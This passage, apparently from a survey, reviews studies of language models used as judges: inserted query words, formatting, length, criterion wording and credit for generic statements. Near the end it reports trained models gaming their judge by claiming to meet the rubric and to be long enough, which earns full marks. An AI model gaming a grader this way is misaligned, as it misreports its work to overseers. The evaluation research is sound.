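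The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between groups of texts. Suppose a second writing program produces replies that repeat more of the customer's words, and the judge's specificity for these replies is only 0.4. If 52% of them deserve to pass, the judge will pass about 76%. Applying the formula with the old specificity of 0.7 still gives 76%, so the new program looks much better than the old one, although the two are equally good. The shop would need to measure the error rates separately for each program. Even then, the formula corrects only the total and cannot identify which replies passed by mistake.

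### Replacing human raters

People disagree with one another too, so a judge need not match them perfectly to be a reasonable substitute. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide. It requires at least three people who rate the same 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person and compare that person's rating of each text with the ratings of the others. Do the same for the judge's rating.
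2. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge was at least as close to the others as the person was, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
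4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for making several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts rate 100 of the shop's replies, and we compare the judge with the first expert by checking whose ratings are closer to those of the other two. The judge is at least as close as the expert on 80 replies, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins clearly. With an allowance of 0.1, the same results are not enough for it to win. The outcome therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the shop will give up to save money.

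Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With zero-shot prompts, at least one model passed on eight of them. The exceptions were a set of chatbot conversations and SummEval, a set of news summaries. On SummEval, the shares from the test contradicted the correlations with people's scores. Mistral 7B had a correlation of only 0.12, but on an average of 62% of the summaries, its score was at least as close to the other people's scores as the left-out person's was. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and a share of 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. When one score is very common, a judge that keeps giving it will often be close to people's scores without telling good summaries from bad.

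The test requires the same people to rate every text, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. On SummEval, people's agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so agreement had to stay at or above 0.56 with the judge included. It fell to 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra and rose to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

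Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Zero-shot prompts did about as well, at 37%. Taking the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the pass rate to 47%, though it also gave judges more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. With the default prompt, no model passed on a dataset about persuasion.

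Omar and colleagues advise against the test when people barely agree with one another, because a judge that answers at random can then pass. The test also cannot detect a mistake that people and the judge share, and it covers only texts like those in the sample. If few of the sampled replies repeat a request without meeting it, a judge that overrates such replies can still pass.

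## The effect of shared vocabulary

An ordinary sample may contain few texts that repeat a goal's wording without meeting the goal, so search researchers have made such texts themselves. They add a query's words to a passage that does not answer the query and check whether the judge gives it a higher label. The passage still does not answer the query, so a higher label means that the judge is responding to wording instead of substance.

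### Errors on ordinary search results

In 2024, Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models with the professional assessors who label passages for TREC. The models were Claude 3 Haiku and Opus from Anthropic, Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, two sizes of Llama 3 from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Each model labelled 4,222 query-passage pairs from 0 to 3 with each of the basic, rationale and utility prompts. The passages were top-ten results from seven search systems, so even the useless ones looked plausible.

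The table shows the five larger models with the basic prompt, the shortest of the three. A label of 2 or 3 counts as "relevant". The human assessors found 33% of the passages relevant.

| Judge | Passages it called relevant | Share of these that people also called relevant | Query words in wrongly accepted passages | Query words in rightly rejected passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 75% | 66% |
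| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 78% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 81% | 71% |

People agreed with these judges' rejections 84% to 98% of the time, but much less often with their acceptances. Alaofi and colleagues read the disagreements and noticed that many wrongly accepted passages contained the query's words but nothing useful. Word counts were consistent with this for all nine models. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it rightly accepted and 69% for those it rightly rejected.

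The counts do not prove that shared words caused the errors. A passage that shares many words with a query is usually about the same subject, which makes it easy to mistake for an answer however it is worded. Of all the models, GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages with the highest share of query words, yet it was hard to mislead with words alone.

### Queries inserted into nonsense

To separate the effect of shared words from that of a shared subject, Alaofi and colleagues made passages that were useless for answering the queries. For each of 53 queries, they drew 100 words at random from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. For each of the 27 combinations of model and prompt, they also picked 50 real passages that both the judge and the human assessors had found irrelevant. They then inserted the query into each passage, either whole or as separate words at random positions,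 which left the correct label at 0.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score of 3, the label for an exact answer, to about 26% of the passages that consisted of random words with the whole query inserted.

GPT-4 made fewer of these errors with the two longer prompts. It also made fewer when the query's words were scattered than when the query was intact, even though the passage contained the same words, so shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the errors. GPT-4 may have treated an intact question as a sign that an answer was nearby, since on real web pages a question often comes just before its answer.

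The models misjudged the real passages more often, but by less. GPT-4 mostly gave them a 1, the label for passages that only seem related to the query. Some of these labels are defensible, because the scale does not specify whether a passage that merely contains the query counts as related to it. That ambiguity does not justify giving nonsense a 3.

Alaofi and colleagues compared the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a judge's labels and the correct ones. Since the correct label was always 0, this equals the judge's average label. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's labels of 3 alone would add 0.78 to its average for the nonsense passages. Most of the nine models made errors of this kind to some degree. GPT-4o mostly avoided them when the query appeared in nonsense, but less so when it appeared in a real passage.

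The effect did not weaken when the nonsense passage grew to 200 or 400 words and still contained the query only once. Most models showed no consistent change, and GPT-4 made more errors.

Alaofi and colleagues also tested passages that opened with a sentence stating that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. Four of the five larger models, all but Command-R+, still gave every nonsense passage a 0. The query's words therefore misled these four models more than a plain assertion of relevance did.

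### Agreement with people and resistance to inserted words

Judges that agreed better with people were usually harder to mislead. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa on the ordinary passages and the average error on the inserted queries was −0.68. Agreement with people therefore accounts for a little less than half of the variation in that error (r² = 0.46).

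With the basic prompt, the model's scores agreed well with people's, but the model was substantially easier to mislead than that agreement suggested. A shop that chose a prompt by comparing the model's scores with its staff's could therefore end up with one that gives high marks to responses that copy the request.

Memorization may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues point out that recent models may have seen TREC's passages and human labels in training. A model that had memorized some of the labels would agree with people more closely without being any better at judging passages. It could not have memorized a passage that researchers had just made from random words.

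These errors are also especially harmful when judges label search results. Search systems find many passages because they contain the query's words, so the passages that need labels include many irrelevant ones that share many words with the query. If a judge labels these passages relevant, a search system trained on its labels learns to return more of them. Alaofi and colleagues warn of this risk but did not train a system to measure it.

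### An answer without the words

The text that Alaofi and colleagues inserted had the query's words but never an answer. In 2026, Yu and colleagues added the opposite case, an answer with none of the query's words. For the query "do goldfish grow", they had three sentences:

- Answer only: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." Cyprinids are the carp family, which includes goldfish.
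- Words only: a statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of how words can be grouped.
- Query only: "do goldfish grow".

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers for all the queries, and the researchers checked them by hand. Very common words such as "do" did not count as query words. The researchers added one sentence at a time to the beginning of passages that both the human assessors and the judge had labelled irrelevant. The judges were the four small models whose overrating Yu and colleagues had already measured.

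A judge that scored substance would raise its label when the answer was inserted and leave it at 0 for the other two sentences. Gemma 3 4B instead gave similar labels to passages with the answer and passages with only the query's words. When the query itself was inserted, it gave most of the passages a 3, so passages with the query scored higher than otherwise identical passages with the answer.

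Qwen 3 8B did much better. It mostly scored 0 when the sentence contained the words without an answer. Inserting the query had relatively little effect on its scores or on Mistral 7B's. Even a small model can therefore avoid depending strongly on shared words, though these two were the largest of the four.

Most of the models gave a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3, to passages that contained the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize relevance when a passage lacks the query's words. A 1 is too low, because it is meant for passages that do not answer the query. But a 2 is meant for answers that are unclear or hidden among other information, so it seems right for a passage with one useful sentence followed by a paragraph about something else.

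The low labels may also partly reflect the obscure wording of the answers. To avoid "goldfish", Gemini had to write "orange cyprinids", a phrase many people would have to look up. A normal paraphrase, such as "returning your shipping fee" for "refunding the delivery charge", is much easier to understand.

It would have helped to include a fourth sentence with both the query's words and the answer, such as "Goldfish grow throughout their lives." The difference between its labels and those of the cyprinid sentence would show how much credit a correct answer loses by using other words. Without it, the experiment shows that a text can gain undeserved credit by repeating the query, but doesn't measure this loss. The loss matters to a council that tested every school's water and reported this in its own words, because its report could be scored too low.

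Yu and colleagues used variants of a single prompt, and the earlier results for GPT-4 suggest that another prompt could have changed the size of the effect. They also inserted the sentences at the beginning of the passage because earlier research had found that insertions have the most influence there, so the same sentences would probably have had less effect further down.

### Rewriting whole passages

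In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues changed the form of passages while trying to keep their substance. For each query and judge, they took up to 20 passages from each label the judge had given. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote every passage in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as a longer version. The researchers then dropped any rewrite that Gemini judged to have changed the original meaning.

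The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects on the labels. All four models gave summaries lower labels than the original passages. Longer versions raised labels that had started low, but sometimes lowered labels that had started high.

Yu and colleagues interpret the lower labels for summaries as a bias against short passages. The labels could also be lower because the summaries lost some of the query's words or the answer itself. A faithful summary of an article about goldfish can omit the sentence about growth, and Gemini was checking whether the summary kept the article's meaning, not whether it answered a particular query.

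The result for longer versions is harder to interpret because of how the researchers selected the passages. A label that starts at 0 cannot fall and one that starts at 3 cannot rise, so if rewriting merely made the judges less predictable, low labels would rise and high labels would fall, which is roughly what happened. The finding on active and passive voice does not have this problem, since both kinds of rewrite started from the same passages.

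### Human readers and matching words

People also match words when they cannot follow a text. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared experts with general raters on queries that require specialist knowledge. The general raters gave shallower and less accurate ratings. They often seemed to give up on understanding the query and fall back on surface features such as matching keywords.

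Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, note that those queries were about programming and biomedicine. In their own experiments, people chose between two sets of ten search results, one known to be better on average. They picked the better set more consistently when the query came from their own search history than when it came from a stranger's, which Chouldechova and Mease attribute to background knowledge. They did not measure whether people relied less on matching words for their own queries, but the result fits the idea that a reader who knows what is wanted needs surface clues less.

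The comparison suggests that readers match words when they do not understand what they are reading. A small language model may often be in the same position as a general rater judging a biomedical query. This would explain why inserted words tended to affect the more capable models' scores less, although it is only an analogy.

When people do understand a text, they pay attention to much more than the query's words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, tracked people's eye movements as they judged documents. Document features unrelated to the query were better predictors of where people looked than features related to it. However, where people look may differ from what decides their rating.

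Neither Alaofi and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues had people label the altered passages, so the human error rate on these tests is unknown. Few people would give random words a 3, but some might well give a 1 to a real passage with the query in it. A shop choosing between a language model and a hurried employee would need to know the error rates of both.

### When shared words are a useful clue

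A judge may be right to give some weight to shared words, since good answers usually repeat part of the question. On the ordinary search results, the passages that GPT-4 rightly accepted contained only slightly more of the query's words than those it rightly rejected, partly because the search systems had already selected passages with many matching words. The difference between a relevant passage and a random web page would be far larger.

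Shared vocabulary should stop being a useful clue once the judge has understood the text. A letter headed "Your refund" probably grants a refund, but someone who has read the whole letter and found none should ignore the heading. A judge that is unsure what it has read may score more accurately by giving the heading some weight, as long as headings usually match the contents.

The insertion experiments deliberately break the usual link between words and relevance, so they show what a judge relies on but not how often it errs on ordinary texts. The 26% for GPT-4 doesn't estimate how many search results the model would overrate in practice, where almost no passages consist of random words.

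Shared vocabulary can also fail to reflect substance outside the laboratory. Website owners have long practised "keyword stuffing", filling a page with popular search terms so that it ranks higher. Once writers know that a language model will grade their work, they can add the goal's words with almost no effort, which makes those words a less reliable sign of substance.

### Code with the right names and the wrong content

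Some evidence from a newer model suggests the opposite. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write code that reproduces the methods of 30 machine-learning papers. It divided the papers into 1,491 requirements, such as a particular setting or a step in an algorithm. Twelve combinations of a model and supporting software wrote the code, and GPT-5.5 scored how well the code met each requirement, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

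Here a requirement is the goal text and the code is the candidate text. Code can easily share a requirement's words without meeting it, because a programmer can give a function any name. Of the 17,892 scores, 7,034 were zeros. In 40.8% of these, according to Hu and colleagues, the judge found code that contained the requirement's keywords but, in its assessment, did something else. In another 3.7%, the keywords appeared only in places such as comments, which don't affect what a program does.

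In one published example, a paper defined its method with an equation, and the agent's code included a line that cited the equation by number and began to write it out. The judge found this line and code that calculated some of the equation's parts, but it gave a score of only 0.25 because nothing in the code combined the parts. A judge that mainly matched words would have given a much higher score.

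Hu and colleagues also checked 200 scores by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a method was incomplete, which earns 0.5, or missing its core, which earns 0.25. Code with the right names but no real content does not seem to have caused many errors in that sample.

These results may reflect the prompt's instructions as much as the model. The prompt told GPT-5.5 to be strict, to prefer lower scores unless it could see the required mechanism in the code, and to treat documentation only as supporting evidence. GPT-5.5 might have given more credit for matching names if the prompt had simply asked for a score from 0 to 1.

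A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 did not score every requirement. A filter with five fixed rules first gave a zero to about 30% to 40% of them. That is 5,400 to 7,200 zeros, at least three quarters of the total, which leaves at most about 1,700 that GPT-5.5 could have given. But 40.8% of all the zeros is about 2,900. Unless the filter removed fewer requirements than reported, many of the rejections attributed to the judge must have come from the rules.

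One of those rules gives a zero when the code doesn't contain the requirement's keywords, so correct code that uses different names could fail before it reaches the model. The system's scores therefore depend partly on wording, even if GPT-5.5's judgments do not.

The 40.8% figure itself comes from word matching. Hu and colleagues classified the zeros by searching the judge's written reasons for certain terms, and about 30% of the zeros fit no category. The figure also covers only rejections, so it does not show how often GPT-5.5 accepted wrong implementations because of their names. The only evidence on that is the hand-checked sample of 200.

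SA-Bench shows that a 2026 judge with a precise requirement and a strict prompt can disregard matching words. It is weaker evidence than an insertion experiment because it did not compare scores before and after adding the keywords.

### Newer models and longer goals

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a version of either insertion experiment using that year's strongest models. The newest model Alaofi and colleagues tested was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues used judges with three to eight billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good home computer.

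Within each study, better models were generally harder to fool, GPT-4o more so than GPT-4 and Qwen more so than Gemma. The leading judges of 2026 would therefore probably give very few 3s to random words. It is less clear how they would score the shop's third draft, which repeats the customer's request without granting it. The draft is fluent, polite and on topic, so a judge has to notice what is missing, not just recognize nonsense.

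Neither experiment tests long goal texts. "Do goldfish grow" has three words and can be answered with one fact, while a lobby group's submission can run to many pages and contain dozens of requests. Yu and colleagues plan to test longer documents, but that would mainly lengthen the candidate texts.

A longer goal text could make the problem better or worse. Any policy on the same subject will share much of a long submission's vocabulary, whether or not it grants the requests, so a good judge has less reason to use shared words as a guide. But checking dozens of requests is much harder than looking for one fact, and a judge that loses track of them may rely on similar wording instead, as the general raters did with queries they could not understand.

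## The effect of length, style and the phrasing of the goal

A judge can also give a text credit for its presentation, even when the text shares no more words with the goal. Suppose the furniture shop has two drafts that both grant the refund and omit the date. One is a short plain paragraph, and the other has headings, bullet points and a closing paragraph about the shop's commitment to service. The customer gets the same thing from both, so they deserve the same score for substance. Bullet points are no evidence of whether the shop will pay, whereas shared words are at least a clue to a draft's subject.

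### Formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how strongly five judges responded to formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content. One was plain prose and the other was in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges picked the better version or called a tie. The bias score is

b = P(prefers Markdown) − P(prefers prose),

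which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a judge with no preference. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table also gives each judge's preference for longer answers on the same scale, and the share of 30 pairs in which it chose Markdown.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for longer answers | Markdown chosen in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
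| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

The preference for Markdown depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, their bias scores were only 0.25 and 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each subject had only ten questions, so these figures are rough.

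Soumik found much less bias from position than from formatting, at most 0.04 towards the answer shown first. But that test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily score as a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used answers that differed and found an average preference of 0.14 for the one shown first, and 0.48 when the judge was the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between the two biases is therefore probably smaller than Soumik's figures suggest.

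### Length

To test length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers, averaging 64 words, and expand them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama clearly preferred the longer answers. Claude scored −0.12, where a negative score means a preference for short answers, but with 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as 0.28. When the prompt required step-by-step analysis, Claude's score changed to +0.06 and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26. The evidence that some judges favor long answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that any judge favors short ones.

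In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a preference for whichever answer was longer, so the extra length was not always padding.

A judge that prefers longer answers may still take content into account. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. This test is easy because more than half of the answer is missing, so a judge could pass it and still overlook a missing date.

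### Lists, jargon and tone

Soumik chose in advance which features to test. In *Auditing the Judge*, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University instead looked for features that might explain why judges disagreed with people. They started from 1,830 such disagreements in five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. *Auditing the Judge* explains that they then modified the input in cases where the judge and people had agreed, and measured how the judge's decisions shifted.

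| Feature | Average share of choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average of the five is 16.0%. The 28.6% figure in EconoTimes is for lists alone, as its article shows, although its summary gives it as the overall average. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices when answers became comprehensive lists, and 36.6% in separate tests that changed the length of the answers.

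Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation. The reversal rates for jargon and narrative structure are about as high as the rate at which one of Yagubyan's models contradicted its own majority verdict at a temperature of 0 with no edits.

A reversal is also a fault only if the rewrite left the substance unchanged. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list, one of the researchers' "controlled input modifications", can easily add points that the original lacked. A focus on implementation may add practical steps, which some questions ask for. Professional tone is a cleaner test because a writer can change it without adding information. The researchers started from cases where people agreed with the judge, but people might also have changed their minds after reading the new version.

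Code allows a stricter test, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues gave judges equivalent programs that differed in features such as variable names, comments and formatting, and found that these differences systematically affected the judgments. Slightly longer variable names made the judgments more favorable, and adding meaningless code could lead judges to accept an incorrect program.

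Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google still warns users in its October guidance that LLM judges prefer longer answers and give undue weight to grammar or formatting. The guidance doesn't measure these faults in the newest models.

### Corrections and agreement with people

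Soumik also tested whether better prompting would bring judges closer to people, using 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench with human preferences. The basic prompt asked for a verdict and a reason. The alternatives were:

- Both orders: run the prompt twice with the answers swapped, and call a tie if the verdicts differ.
- Rubric: score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning as well as giving a verdict.
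- Step by step: write out an analysis before the verdict.
- Combined: use the rubric and the analysis in one prompt, and run it in both orders.

| Judge | Basic | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
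| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Any changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

These gains did not come from removing the preference for style. With the combined method, Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely fell, from 0.76 to 0.74. Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers. Part of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama probably came from calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while these two judges called 4% ties with the basic prompt, and 16% and 20% with the combined method. Claude's gain must have another source, since it called fewer ties with the combined method than with the basic prompt.

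Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for Markdown more reliably, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also helped on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy for all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A shop worried about polished but empty replies should therefore not choose a correction based on its results on ordinary texts.

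### Whether good presentation is part of quality

One could argue that the judges are right to prefer headings and lists, because these help readers. Soumik's results give this some support, since the preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where clear steps are useful, and weakest for stories and poems, where bullet points would be out of place.

To check, Soumik and a volunteer read the 30 pairs in the table's last column and picked the version they would rather use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, well below the rate for four of the five judges. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests the choice hardly mattered to them. Two readers, one of them the study's author, are too few to establish what people in general prefer. Llama called many ties and chose prose only 3% of the time, so its 73% understates its preference for Markdown.

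Adding more human readers would not settle whether a score reflects substance or wording, because people can also give too much weight to style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and language models.

Whether the defense succeeds depends on what the judge is asked. If the shop asks "Is this a good reply?", a moderate preference for a well-organized draft is reasonable, because clarity is part of what makes a reply good. But formatting cannot change the right answer to "Does this reply grant the refund and give the date?" Similarly, a council that tested 30 of its 60 schools has done half of what the parents asked, whether it reports this in a paragraph or under six headings.

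Some goals include presentation. The parents could ask for the readings in a table, and a customer could ask for an explanation in plain language. The scoring scale can also take presentation into account. Alaofi and colleagues' search scale gives unclear answers a lower score, so better formatting can legitimately raise a passage from a 2 to a 3, but it cannot justify a 3 for a passage with no answer.

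A difference between the scores of a formatted and a plain version does not show which score is wrong, because formatting may also help the judge find information. If a judge overlooks a date in a long paragraph but finds it in a bullet point, the formatted version deserves its higher score and the plain version's score is too low.

Readability can't excuse a judge's preference for the better-looking answer when that answer is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges on pairs in which the wrong answer has professional formatting, such as typeset equations and labelled steps, and the correct answer is in plain text. LLMBar tests a similar weakness, and with the basic prompt Soumik's judges failed to pick the better answer in 16.5% to 33.5% of its comparisons.

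### From choices between texts to single scores

Soumik's experiments and the reversal rates in *Auditing the Judge* are both based on choices between two texts. Such choices show how often style changes the judge's pick, but not how many points it adds to a score. Suppose bullet points raise a judge's score by 0.2 out of 10. If two drafts have the same content, the judge might choose the one with bullet points almost every time. Scored separately, the drafts might get 7.2 and 7.0, a difference too small to matter unless the pass mark lies between them.

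Pointwise scoring has a different weakness. The judge scores one draft at a time, so it has no second draft for a comparison that would show the extra credit is for style alone. The shop can subtract this credit as a constant offset if all its drafts have the same format, but if only one of two writing programs uses bullet points, that program's scores will stay too high.

Direct evidence on single scores is mixed. In Nam and colleagues' study, rewriting text in a formal style barely changed the similarity scores that language models gave. Yu and colleagues' small judge models gave lower labels to summarized passages than to the originals, perhaps because some summaries left out the answer.

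*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model by padding people's responses. Padding that named the skill being assessed or rephrased the question's scenario did not raise the scores, and duplicating text generally lowered them. Spelling errors had little effect until they affected more than 30% of the characters. Older scoring systems had rewarded duplicated text, so this is progress, though the study tested only one system.

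*NoeVera* (2026) found a similarly small effect of length when two judges from different model families scored AI systems' responses against rubrics. Adjusting for length changed the scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change any ranking. Responses earned credit for correct, suitably qualified decisions, which padding does not supply.

Style seems to matter more when the criterion is vague. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge scored 120 stories and gave those with shorter sentences higher scores on most qualities. The correlation between sentence length and the score for how engaging a story was came to −0.70. People's preferences were less broadly related to such surface features. The stories also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that short sentences raised the scores.

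This pattern suggests that style affects scores less when the criterion is precise, but precision does not remove the effect completely. Whether a program works is about as precise as a criterion can be, yet the length of variable names still affected the scores from Moon and colleagues' judges.

### The wording of the criterion

A verdict can also depend on how the criterion is worded and very little on the candidate text. Earlier experiments showed that paraphrasing a prompt or reordering its score descriptions can change a judge's scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* examines whether someone could predict the verdict from the criterion alone.

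The main data came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models wrote responses, and a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each response met its criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of the criteria and their verdicts and had it predict the verdicts for the rest. The classifier did not see the conversations or the responses.

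The classifier's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passes and the share of fails that the classifier predicts correctly, so always guessing the more common verdict gives 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, for Gemma's responses, the classifier was right 83% of the time, while always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89% of the time.

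Verdicts can be predictable from a criterion's wording and still be correct, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording shows it. Most responses will pass "advises the patient to see a doctor" and many will fail "gives the correct starting dose", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. The words that predicted a failing verdict included "fails" and "not". A criterion that begins with "fails to" may describe a fault, which a good response should not have. It would help to know how well the same classifier predicts human experts' verdicts. If it did equally well, the cues would reflect the criteria's difficulty rather than a fault in the judge.

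To test the judge more directly, the researchers had another model write two responses for each of 493 criteria, one to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge passed the good response and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts. In 17.8% of the pairs, it did the opposite. It passed 59% of the responses meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. The small model that wrote the responses may have made mistakes, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

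As noted earlier, the verdict usually stayed the same when the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the response. This result is hard to interpret because nearly all the unchanged verdicts were fails, and a response can correctly fail both versions of some criteria. For example, a response that never mentions a dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose". The judge is also a small model from 2024, and the researchers do not claim that a criterion's wording causes its verdict.

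If a judge decided mainly from the criterion, it would treat all candidates alike. A preference for shared words or bullet points, by contrast, favors some candidates over others, so a writer can exploit it. Under the shop's rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a judge that always passed the refund and the method of payment but always failed the date would give every draft 0.7, including the one that only repeats the customer's request. Rewriting a draft would not change its score, but rewording the criterion about the date might raise every draft's score at once.

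## Credit for claims and generic statements, and its growth in training

A judge can also award a criterion's points to a response that does nothing the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary by region, without asking where the patient lives or giving a schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

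Fan and Yoon call it *Vacuous Credit* when a response gets a high score on a criterion but lacks the information or action the criterion requires. Loosely worded criteria can contribute. If the criterion were "considers the patient's location", a remark about regional guidelines could arguably meet it. But a judge may also award the points for a precise criterion when the response contains no evidence of meeting it.

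The furniture shop would have the same problem if a draft earned the points for giving the refund date by saying "refund dates depend on your bank". The sentence is true, sensible and on topic, but it gives no date. It uses no bullet points and few of the customer's words, so even a judge that ignores formatting and shared vocabulary could give it the points.

### Removing the required content

To test whether credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during their training of a model. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one that removed everything meeting a chosen criterion but kept the generic statements, and one that removed the generic statements but kept the required content. Two judges then scored the original and edited responses. The table shows how many of the original awards remained.

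| Judge | Required content removed | Only generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that relied on the required content would withdraw most of its awards when that content was removed. The last column is a control that shows how often an award disappears when the response still meets the criterion. Removing the required content eliminated only 11 more of GPT-4o-mini's awards per 100 than removing generic statements did, and only 25 more of GPT-5.4-mini's. The missing content affected both judges' decisions, but most of their awards did not depend on it.

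Some of the remaining awards may have been correct, because GPT-5.5 could have left traces of the required content. Other responses may never have contained that content, in which case the awards were unfounded from the start but don't show that a judge overlooked a deletion.

The 82.0% is also not an error rate for ordinary texts, because the responses came from a model that was learning what a judge rewards, and the test included only those that had already earned credit. Both judges are small, cheap models, which developers often choose because training requires a very large number of scores. The strongest judges of 2026 might do better.

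### Responses that vouch for themselves

One of the councils in the earlier example falsely reported that it had fully met the parents' goal. A model can learn to write such reports if a judge rewards them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models in two stages to answer science questions. In their baseline, the small model first imitated complete answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to score as high as possible on it. The small model then wrote its own answers and received scores from the judge Qwen3-32B as rewards.

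After 600 steps of the second stage, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's responses for mentions of the rubric or assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. When the task was to derive a formula in statistical physics, the baseline's response stated that it covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A response from a model trained by another method contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

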